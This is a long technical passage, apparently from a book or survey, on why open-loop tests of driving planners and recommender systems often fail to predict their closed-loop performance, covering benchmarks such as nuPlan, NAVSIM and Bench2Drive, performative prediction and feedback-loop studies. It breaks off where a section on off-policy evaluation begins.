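Of these problems, only the missing drift and the unresponsive traffic follow directly from open-loop testing. A better measure could avoid penalizing valid alternative trajectories without any simulation, and a better choice of recordings could make the car's speed less predictive of its recorded trajectory. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results comes from leaving the loop open and how much comes from a poor measure.

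### Same error, different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The networks differed in training data, depth, loss function and other settings. An automated expert supplied the throttle and brake values, so only steering was tested. The researchers measured each network's steering error on recorded drives at several points in its training, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data.

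For the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value. Three networks had almost the same error in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 4, 36 and 56 percent of their trips there. Of two other networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a large but brief steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

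Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation without closing the loop. It rose to 0.54 on recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering to make the expert recover, and to 0.77 when they added images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. Such images resemble what a car would see after turning off course, so they test the model in some of the situations that its own mistakes would produce. Changing the error measure also raised the correlation. With only the forward camera and no disturbances, it was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for an error rate based only on whether the network steered left, right or straight.

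These results came from tests of steering alone in simple towns. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. It used a wider range of driving measures and found even weaker correlations. The researchers improved the correlation by more than 13 percent over earlier measures by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts of it switched off and measured how much its outputs varied.

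### nuPlan: 40 points for driving the same way

The nuPlan dataset contains 1,300 hours of real driving and a simulator that replays it in 15-second scenarios. nuPlan gives each planner three scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score rewards paths that stay close to the human driver's position and heading over eight seconds. The two closed-loop scores reward staying on the road, avoiding at-fault collisions, making progress, driving comfortably and keeping to the speed limit. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths for one closed-loop score and react to the planner's car for the second.

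The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration to

$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2 ,$$

where a is the acceleration limit, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the car ahead, s\* the safety margin, and δ an exponent chosen by hand. A car following this rule speeds up until it nears its target speed or gets close to the car ahead.

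In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used the same rule as a planner and built two more. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the center line of the lane ahead and the car's own motion over the past two seconds, but no information about other road users. PDM-Closed, which uses no learning, generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three lane positions, simulates each, and uses a set of rules to pick the best. They compared these planners with three published learned planners on 1,118 scenarios.

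| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

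PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner even though it could not detect other cars. Across the six planners other than the hybrid, the rank correlation between open-loop score and reactive closed-loop score is about −0.75, so choosing a planner by its open-loop score would have been worse than choosing at random.

Changing a single parameter or input could also move the scores in opposite directions. Cutting IDM's acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 meters per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its reactive score from 77 to 54. A version of PDM-Open with neither the center line nor past motion scored 69 in open loop and 51 with reactive traffic. Adding past motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the reactive score to 38. In recordings, past motion comes from a competent human, but in closed loop it comes from the network, which then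 extrapolates its own errors. The noise-trained robot arms in the previous section had a similar problem, since the arm's position was a good clue only while a human was moving it.

PDM-Hybrid provides the clearest evidence of a fault in the measure. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. To build PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues kept those two seconds of PDM-Closed's plans and had a network adjust the rest to look more like human driving. The car drove exactly as before, but its open-loop score rose from 44 to 84. Dauner and colleagues recommend limiting such comparisons to the short stretch that affects the driving.

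The closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. PDM-Closed's rules for picking a path closely resemble nuPlan's scoring rules, so some of its lead may come from optimizing directly for the test. The human's path scores 94 with recorded traffic but only 80 when the traffic reacts. The drop must come from the simulated drivers, because nothing else changed. Dauner and colleagues describe these drivers as unrealistically passive and the recorded ones as too aggressive, since the recorded drivers continue as if the tested car weren't there.

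### nuScenes: planning without looking

Around the same time, many groups were developing *end-to-end* planners, single trained systems that turn camera images into a path. They commonly tested these planners on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, by measuring displacement error over three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two leading systems, UniAD and VAD, with a small network called Ego-MLP. Its only inputs were the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left".

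Ego-MLP had an average error of 0.35 meters, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD. UniAD and VAD also received data on the car's own motion in these tests, and without it their errors rose to 1.03 and 1.25 meters. Even a rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed did better, with an error of 0.83 meters. When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 meters per second, the paths became absurd.

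Much of this is because 73.9 percent of the dataset consists of driving straight ahead. The usual collision measure didn't distinguish Ego-MLP from UniAD either, as both had a collision rate of 0.37 percent. Li and colleagues therefore counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's paths did so 2.93 percent of the time, VAD's 2.47 percent and UniAD's 1.59 percent. This test is still open loop, but a planner needs information about where the road is to do well on it.

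The version of PDM-Open that received only past motion gives some idea of how a network like Ego-MLP would drive. It scored 72 in open loop, higher than PlanCNN, but its closed-loop scores of 34 and 38 were lower than those of every planner in the table above.

### A better open-loop score

NAVSIM keeps the recordings but drops the comparison with the human's path. It simulates a planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic and computes

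$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC are multiplied with the rest of the score, a serious collision or leaving the road reduces the whole score to zero. Passing the branch on either side can now earn full marks, while driving into it lowers the score.

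Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners, runs them in CARLA on 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. Its driving score is

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i\prod_{j} p_{ij},$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route i that the car completed and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for an infraction on it, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but does both of these gets 42 points for it. The two scores value progress very differently. By its formula, NAVSIM would give 58 out of 100 to a plan that went nowhere but passed every other check. On Bench2Drive, a car that never moved would score zero.

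*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published open-loop and closed-loop results. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the driving score across seven methods, though the seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14. Lower error is better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. For NAVSIM's score, the paper reports a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods.

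| Method | No collision | On road | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
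| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

These samples are very small. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the NAVSIM correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.98. The interval for displacement error runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, which includes strong correlations in either direction. The two correlations also come from different sets of methods and slightly different scoring protocols. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt are in both sets. NAVSIM ranks these three in the same order as their driving scores, while displacement error reverses that order.

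SafeDrive is the main exception, ranking third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to excessive caution, since SafeDrive leads on every safety measure and Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving, but that explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. The protocol behind these driving scores reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it on Bench2Drive. It beats them on all four measures in the table, so no formula that rewards higher values of these measures could rank it below them. The cause must be something the measures don't capture, such as how SafeDrive behaves when traffic reacts or after its own small errors. Some of the difference may be noise, because a single model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs.

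Among the separate measures, progress predicted the driving score best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, so that measure did little to distinguish them, and its lower correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant.

NAVSIM is still nearly an open-loop test, since the planner never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts closed-loop results much better than displacement error does, a good part of displacement error's failure came from measuring distance to a human's path rather than from testing in open loop.

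### When both scores improve together

The best evidence for open-loop testing comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of a single design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. The models' open-loop errors fell steadily as training compute increased. The researchers then briefly trained the models further to follow a route and had them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded vehicles and simulated ones that had learned from human driving.

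The number of failed scenarios η fell with training compute C roughly as

$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K,$$

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that would remain however much compute was added. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once.

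Two features of the experiment make this agreement easier to achieve. First, a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the closed-loop score partly measures imitation, which the models were trained to do. Second, the researchers used closed-loop runs to adjust each model's preference for progress until all the models were about equally assertive. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of scale, but someone with only open-loop scores could not have done it.

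Even without these features, the result would not necessarily apply to comparisons between designs. If only compute varies and more of it improves both scores, each open-loop score corresponds to one closed-loop score, and the model that does better on one test also does better on the other. A second design has its own curves relating compute to each score, so the same open-loop score can correspond to a different number of failures. Giving PDM-Open the car's past motion was such a change of design, and it improved one score but worsened the other. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites Waymo's report as showing that the relationship does not hold across architectures, but Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one architecture.

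In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several end-to-end planners in closed loop and found that the correlation with open-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than a single plan. They also argue that improvements from scale do not transfer reliably, whereas Waymo's did transfer, in runs longer than its models' 11-second predictions. One difference is that Waymo's models received a description of the road and the objects on it, while Zhao and colleagues' planners worked from sensor data in a simulator that looked unlike their training data. Zhao and colleagues could largely correct for this change in appearance, and they attribute most of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance to planners that learned to score well on fixed paths instead of reacting and replanning.

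A developer scaling up one design can therefore reasonably use open-loop error to track progress, with occasional closed-loop runs to check that the relationship still holds. Choosing between designs by displacement error is much harder to justify.

### Closed-loop scores need checking too

A closed-loop test of a planner has to ensure that the planner is doing the driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides the planner's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's path and another toward the next point on the route, and uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car is well off course. In some scenarios, this replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames. On a subset of ten routes, turning off the override reduced UniAD's driving score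 from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

The same ten routes show why a test should include a trivial planner for comparison. A planner that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 meters per second and steered toward the route scored 48.57, within five points of UniAD and VAD under the default settings. Ten routes are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a model that completes three of them has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 60 percent.

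A planner should also receive the same kind of input as in training, unless the test is of how it handles a change. UniAD was trained with a navigation point about 5 meters ahead, but Bench2Drive typically placed it about 65 meters ahead. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. With both corrections, VAD scored 46.18 and UniAD 37.58 on all 220 routes, whereas the published scores had UniAD ahead, 45.81 to 42.35.

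Developers need to fix the settings used with the model before testing and report them with the score. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the driving score of one trained model ranged from 69.53 to 74.29 depending on how it chose among speeds it classified as safe. Scores vary about as much between repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between two planners means little without several runs of each under the same settings.

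The tests should also use more than one kind of traffic, because the human's own path scored 14 points lower in nuPlan when the other drivers changed. The drives must last much longer than a single plan, or the planner will hardly encounter the results of its decisions.

Each part of the score needs to measure what its name suggests. Bench2Drive's comfort score divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts the comfortable ones, so every second a car spends stuck counts as comfortable. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and time spent standing still. They replaced it with a score per stretch of road, but had to rerun all eight models because nobody had published the cars' positions and speeds from the original tests. Publishing those records would let others correct a faulty measure without repeating the drives.

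## Recommender systems tested on data they helped to produce

The data in a recommender benchmark mostly show how people responded to an earlier recommender system, whereas the recordings in a driving benchmark show what a human driver did. A video service, for example, ranks its videos for each visitor and displays the top few. Visitors can click only on those videos or on ones they find by searching. The service stores the clicks, and its developers train new models on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. A new model scores well if it ranks the videos from the held-back clicks near the top of its lists. The model with the best score replaces the old system and determines what people see, and therefore what they click on, in the next round.

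Recommender researchers call such an open-loop test *offline evaluation*. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Zangerle and Bauer, who found that more than 70 percent of published recommender studies rely on it.

### How a log favors the system that produced it

Suppose a service has three films and offers one of them to each of 1,000 visitors. The current system strongly prefers film A.

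| Film | Visitors offered it | Chance of a click | Clicks in the log | Share of logged clicks | Clicks if offered to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 30% | 240 | 73% | 300 |
| B | 150 | 40% | 60 | 18% | 400 |
| C | 50 | 60% | 30 | 9% | 600 |

The developers compare two candidate recommenders, one that puts A first for everyone and one that puts C first. On a random sample of the logged clicks, the first recommender's top choice matches the clicked item about 73 percent of the time and the second's about 9 percent. But in use, the second would get twice as many clicks as the first.

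If the developers install the first candidate, the next log contains 300 clicks, all on A. A model that puts A first now scores 100 percent, but the log contains no new evidence about C. If the service instead offered each film in proportion to its clicks in the previous round, C's clicks would double relative to A's every round, equal A's in the fourth log and exceed them from the fifth. Whether the loop entrenches or corrects an early mistake depends on how much the system keeps offering films it currently ranks lower.

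Developers who also recorded the offers could divide clicks by offers, which is a simple form of importance weighting. But their estimate for C would be based on only 50 offers, and they would have no estimate for a film that nobody was offered.

### Comparing logs with fuller records

To measure this bias on real data, researchers need to know how people respond to items that no recommender chose for them. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, used two datasets that contain such responses. In one, 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s music service each rated ten randomly selected songs in addition to the songs they had rated in ordinary use. In the other, 290 people in a simulated shop rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones. (The paper calls the random ratings "open loop" because no deployed system influenced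 them, but tests on either kind of rating are open-loop evaluations.)

The researchers trained 104 models on the ordinary ratings and ranked them twice, once on held-out ordinary ratings and once on the random ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.62 for the songs and 0.20 for the coats. Ignoring ties, the ordinary test therefore ordered about 81 percent of pairs correctly for songs and 60 percent for coats, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

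A few popular items caused much of the disagreement. In one comparison on the music data, a model called BPR scored 0.270 on the ordinary test and one called MF scored 0.266. On 995 of the 1,000 songs, which accounted for 92 percent of the test ratings, MF was better, by 0.250 to 0.218. On the other five songs, BPR led by 0.622 to 0.330, which was enough to put it ahead overall. MF was slightly better on the random ratings. Leaving the most popular items out of the test raised τ from 0.62 to 0.72 for songs and from 0.20 to 0.51 for coats.

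Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute the distortion to the deployed system, but their data cannot fully establish this. They had no record of what the systems had displayed, so they inferred it from how many ratings each item received. Each shopper also chose 24 of the coats they rated, so the weak agreement in the coat data shows that people's own choices, as well as a recommender's, can bias a log.

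*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares ordinary tests with tests that use much denser feedback. One dataset, from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, contains responses for 99.6 percent of all possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. The denser film data come from 51 active users of the MovieLens website, who said how interested they were in films that several algorithms had recommended.

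They compared each of 27 versions of the ordinary test with six measures based on the dense feedback. The versions differed in the items that the models had to rank, the length of the list and the definition of a success. For films, the highest τ was 0.43, or 0.29 when the aim was to put films of strong interest in the top ten. For videos, every version had a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59, so choosing the model with the better test score would have been worse than choosing at random.

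The video model that did best on the dense feedback scored almost zero in some of the ordinary tests. Those tests count a video as a wrong answer if it isn't in the user's held-out record, even if the user would have loved it. A model that recommends good but rarely displayed videos could therefore fail, though Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the low scores. They mention other possible reasons, including that they treated the fraction of a video someone watched as a rating and that they could not split the video data by time. The results are strong evidence that one cannot assume an ordinary test is informative, but they do not establish how often such tests are this misleading.

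### When the model changes the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that people's tastes are fixed and only the records are biased. Recommending items at random can correct that bias, because the responses show what people like now. But a recommender may also change what people like or do, in which case an evaluation can be wrong even if it uses a complete record of their present tastes.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. In a related argument, now known as the Lucas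 critique, Robert Lucas wrote in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one economic policy may break down under another, because people adjust their expectations and behavior. For example, past data on inflation and unemployment may not show what would happen if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs. A click log has the same weakness when developers use it to judge a system that would treat people differently from the one that produced the log.

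Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into the theory of machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

Performative risk is a closed-loop score in which both the mix of situations and the right answers may depend on the model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. Developers who retrain a stable model on data collected after its deployment get the same model back.

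In a simple example, a model makes a single prediction θ, such as how many minutes people will spend on a video. The service promotes the video more when θ is higher, so the mean outcome is 1 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. With squared loss, the best prediction for a fixed dataset is its mean, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. The table starts with data collected when θ was 0.

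| Retraining | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Mean outcome in use | Prediction, ε = 1.2 | Mean outcome in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 5.37 | 7.44 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 2, where the prediction and the outcome agree. With ε = 1.2, they grow without limit, and each model's error in use is 20 percent larger than the last one's. A test on held-out data from the same round would show neither pattern. It would find no bias, because every model in the table predicts the mean of its own training data exactly.

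Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which repeated retraining converges. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β. The data must shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters. If ε is less than γ/β, each retraining multiplies the distance to a unique stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

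The stable model in that example is also optimal, but in general the two differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. For a recommender, imagine two equally common kinds of viewer, X = 1 and X = −1, and a model that gives ½ + θX as the probability that a viewer picks a comedy over a drama. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, because viewers drift toward what the model predicts. The stable and optimal values are

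$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable value is 0.25. The model then predicts a 75 percent chance that the first kind of viewer will pick a comedy, and 75 percent of them do. At the optimal value, 0.33, the model predicts 83 percent, but 77 percent pick one. These predictions are less accurate as probabilities, but the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the model has made viewers more predictable.

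Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from learning. If φ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a new model θ is its loss on present data plus the change in that loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ). An open-loop test measures only the loss on present data. If the stable model were in use, the optimal model would have an error of 0.194 on such a test and would be rejected. Low performative risk is good for the predictor but not necessarily for the people whose behavior it predicts, and rejecting the optimal model might be better for viewers here, since few would want a service to make them more predictable.

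Stability is also weak evidence that a model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it. Developers can check for stability by retraining on current data, but those data are generally little help in predicting how a different model would perform in use.

### What recent theory adds

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that regularization, a standard technique, can keep predictions from growing without limit when developers repeatedly retrain a strongly influential recommender. Regularization adds a penalty for large predictions to the loss. With squared loss and a penalty of strength δ, retraining replaces θ with (1 + εθ)/(1 + δ), which converges if ε lies between 0 and 1 + δ. For ε = 1.2, the prediction diverges without the penalty but settles at 1.25 when δ = 1.

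The mean outcome is then 2.5, twice the prediction, so retraining is now stable but inaccurate. Hardt's result is about what the predictions converge toward. If each video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the model, and the model influences all videos equally, the final predictions are proportional to quality, so the ranking is right even though the predictions themselves are wrong. If the influence varies, the ranking can be wrong too. With δ = 1, a video with quality 1.0 and influence 0.5 ends up with a prediction of 0.67, while one with quality 0.9 and influence 1.2 gets 1.13 and ranks higher.

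A stable model may not exist if people respond abruptly. Suppose that the navigation app from the first section predicts traffic on its side street from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and that drivers fill the street if the prediction is ½ or less and avoid it otherwise. An app that retrains on the latest day alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every day. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that choosing at random among several models avoids this problem. If a no-regret learner, the kind that DAgger's guarantee requires, produced the models, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with more rounds. In the traffic example, training on the average of all past days is enough. The predictions then stay near ½ and are still wrong by about ½ every day, but no fixed prediction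 would have done much better on the traffic that occurred.

### Simulated feedback loops

These theorems show that such effects are possible, but not whether real recommenders have them. Most studies of the question use simulated users, and the results depend heavily on how those users behave.

In an influential 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, users only partly know how much they would enjoy each item, and they choose from a list based on what they know and how the system ranks the items. Compared with random recommendations, the feedback loop led similar users to consume more of the same items. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) report in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* that Chaney's team measured this homogenization by the overlap between each user's history and the most similar user's, and found that homogenization reduced how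 much users benefited.

Mansoury and colleagues began with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated which recommended films people would watch, and added those films to the data with estimated ratings. With all three algorithms they tested, the recommendations became steadily more concentrated on popular films. The records of men and women also grew more alike, mainly because the women's records moved toward those of the whole population, in which men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

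The simulated users chose films by their position in the list, whether or not they would like them, so any recommender that favored popular films would have filled the records with popular films. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Their simulation shows how a log can become a less accurate record of people's tastes, which is the same fault as in the three-film example, repeated over many rounds.

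In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, the tastes themselves change. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). If the user clicks, μ rises by a small amount δ, and if the user sees the item without clicking, μ falls by δ. The expected change each time the item appears is therefore

$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}}-1\right) = \delta\tanh(\mu/2).$$

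If δ is positive, mild interest tends to grow and mild dislike tends to deepen. With δ = 0.01, an initial interest of 1 means a 73 percent chance of a click. On an average path, it takes about 490 appearances for interest to reach 5 and the chance to reach 99 percent. (Jiang's team drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item. Where it is negative, clicking reduces interest, which tends to return to zero.)

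Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing five items per step. All but the one that chose at random soon narrowed their recommendations to about the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. The recommenders that knew users' interests or the values of δ exactly drove interests to extremes fastest, and those that had to learn from clicks did so more slowly. Even random recommendations eventually drove interests to extremes. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that no item appears too often.

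The result depends closely on the assumption that clicking strengthens interest without limit. Someone who gets tired of a topic after the tenth video would behave very differently from the simulated users. The simulation is most useful for showing that studies of real people should measure whether interest rises or falls after repeated exposure, and by how much.

### Simulations in which offline scores worked

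Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, reported results more favorable to open-loop testing. They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, including Chaney's. In the larger environments, with 1,000 users and 1,700 items, they collected 100,000 ratings and calculated each recommender's offline scores. They then let each one recommend items to simulated users, retraining it after every step, until there were 200,000 ratings. In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores generally earned higher average ratings from users.

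This is consistent with the results on real logs, because Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random to remove the bias of an earlier recommender and isolate what happens once the loop starts. They found that testing on a good open-loop dataset can rank recommenders fairly well even though the loop is closed later. The tests on music and videos suggest that ordinary logs are often not good enough for this.

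One exception was a recommender that picked the items with the highest average rating. It was tested in an environment where people grow fonder of topics they see often but tire of too much repetition. Its offline score was almost the same as that of random choice, but it did much better in use because it pushed users toward certain topics. The average preference for each topic started at about 3 out of 5, and by the end it was above 4.5 for two of them. With people's preferences held fixed, the recommender did no better than random choice, so its advantage had come entirely from changing those preferences.

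Another recommender, AutoRec, barely beat random choice at the first step but caught up with the best ones after training on responses to its own recommendations. A live test without retraining would not have shown this improvement. Among the strongest recommenders, higher offline scores brought little improvement in ratings, so Krauth and colleagues doubt the value of pursuing small gains on benchmarks.

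### Experiments on real platforms

Krauth and colleagues cite several studies of deployed systems that found inconsistencies between offline and live performance, and one that predicted live performance from a richer set of offline measures.

Field experiments also provide a check on the simulations. In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a randomized experiment on the audio service Spotify. Some listeners received podcast recommendations based on the music they played, while others received podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast listening and narrowed the range of podcasts that each person played, as one might expect from Jiang's model. But it widened the range across listeners, so people became less alike. Giving everyone in a group the same popular podcasts is itself a way to make them alike, so the experiment does not show whether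 personalized recommendations make people more or less alike than no recommendations would.

In research published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that a feed quickly changes all of its users' attitudes and preferences. It is weaker evidence about tastes in entertainment, which are probably easier to change than political views, and about effects that take years. The experiment also left part of the loop open, because most users kept their usual feeds and people who write posts therefore had little reason to adapt to a chronological one.

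### Testing a recommender in its own loop

A service can get a fairer record of people's present tastes by filling a small share of its slots at random, though some of those recommendations will be poor. If it has a million slots a day and fills one in a thousand this way, it gets 1,000 responses to random recommendations daily. With a catalog of 10,000 items, that is an average of one response per item every ten days, which is too few to judge single items quickly but can be enough to compare whole models. Measuring the same users this way before and after the service introduces a new system also helps distinguish a change in their tastes from a change in the log alone.

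To test the feedback loop, developers have to retrain each candidate during the trial only on responses to its own recommendations. If two groups of users receive different recommenders but both models train on everyone's clicks, each model learns partly from data the other produced, so neither group's results show what would happen if one recommender served everybody.

Developers can also estimate the model's influence by retraining at least twice. In the example with ε = 1.2, the first three predictions were 1, 2.2 and 3.64. They rose by 1.2 and then by 1.44, and the ratio of these increases is ε. Hardt proves that this method works when outcomes depend linearly on the model's predictions, even if retraining never converges. The method fails if people's behavior is also changing for other reasons, such as a holiday season, unless the developers can account for those changes.

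The trial has to last long enough for tastes to change. Under Jiang's assumptions, someone who saw an item five times a day would take about 14 weeks to go from mildly interested to almost certain to click. A two-week trial would detect little of that shift, and evaluators could easily mistake the early part of it for success.

A trial should measure more than clicks, because a recommender can get more of them by changing people in ways they would not choose. In Jiang's simulation, the recommender that maximized long-run clicks also drove users' interests to extremes fastest. The trial should also measure how varied people's choices are, whether they are glad afterwards that they watched what they did, and whether they still use the service months later. If the service relies on outside video makers, at least one trial should cover most of the audience in some region or language, so that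 the makers also respond to the recommender being tested.

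## What logged data can tell about a policy that was never run

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of one policy's decisions to estimate how well a different policy would do. It is the main attempt to get a closed-loop score without running the new policy. Its simplest form is dividing clicks by offers, as in the three-film example.

### Reweighting a single decision

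Suppose that in situation x, such as the arrival of a visitor with a certain history, the old policy b chooses action a with probability b(a|x). The service records x, a and the reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The new policy e would choose the same action with probability e(a|x). If q(x, a) is the average reward for that action in that situation, the value of the new policy is

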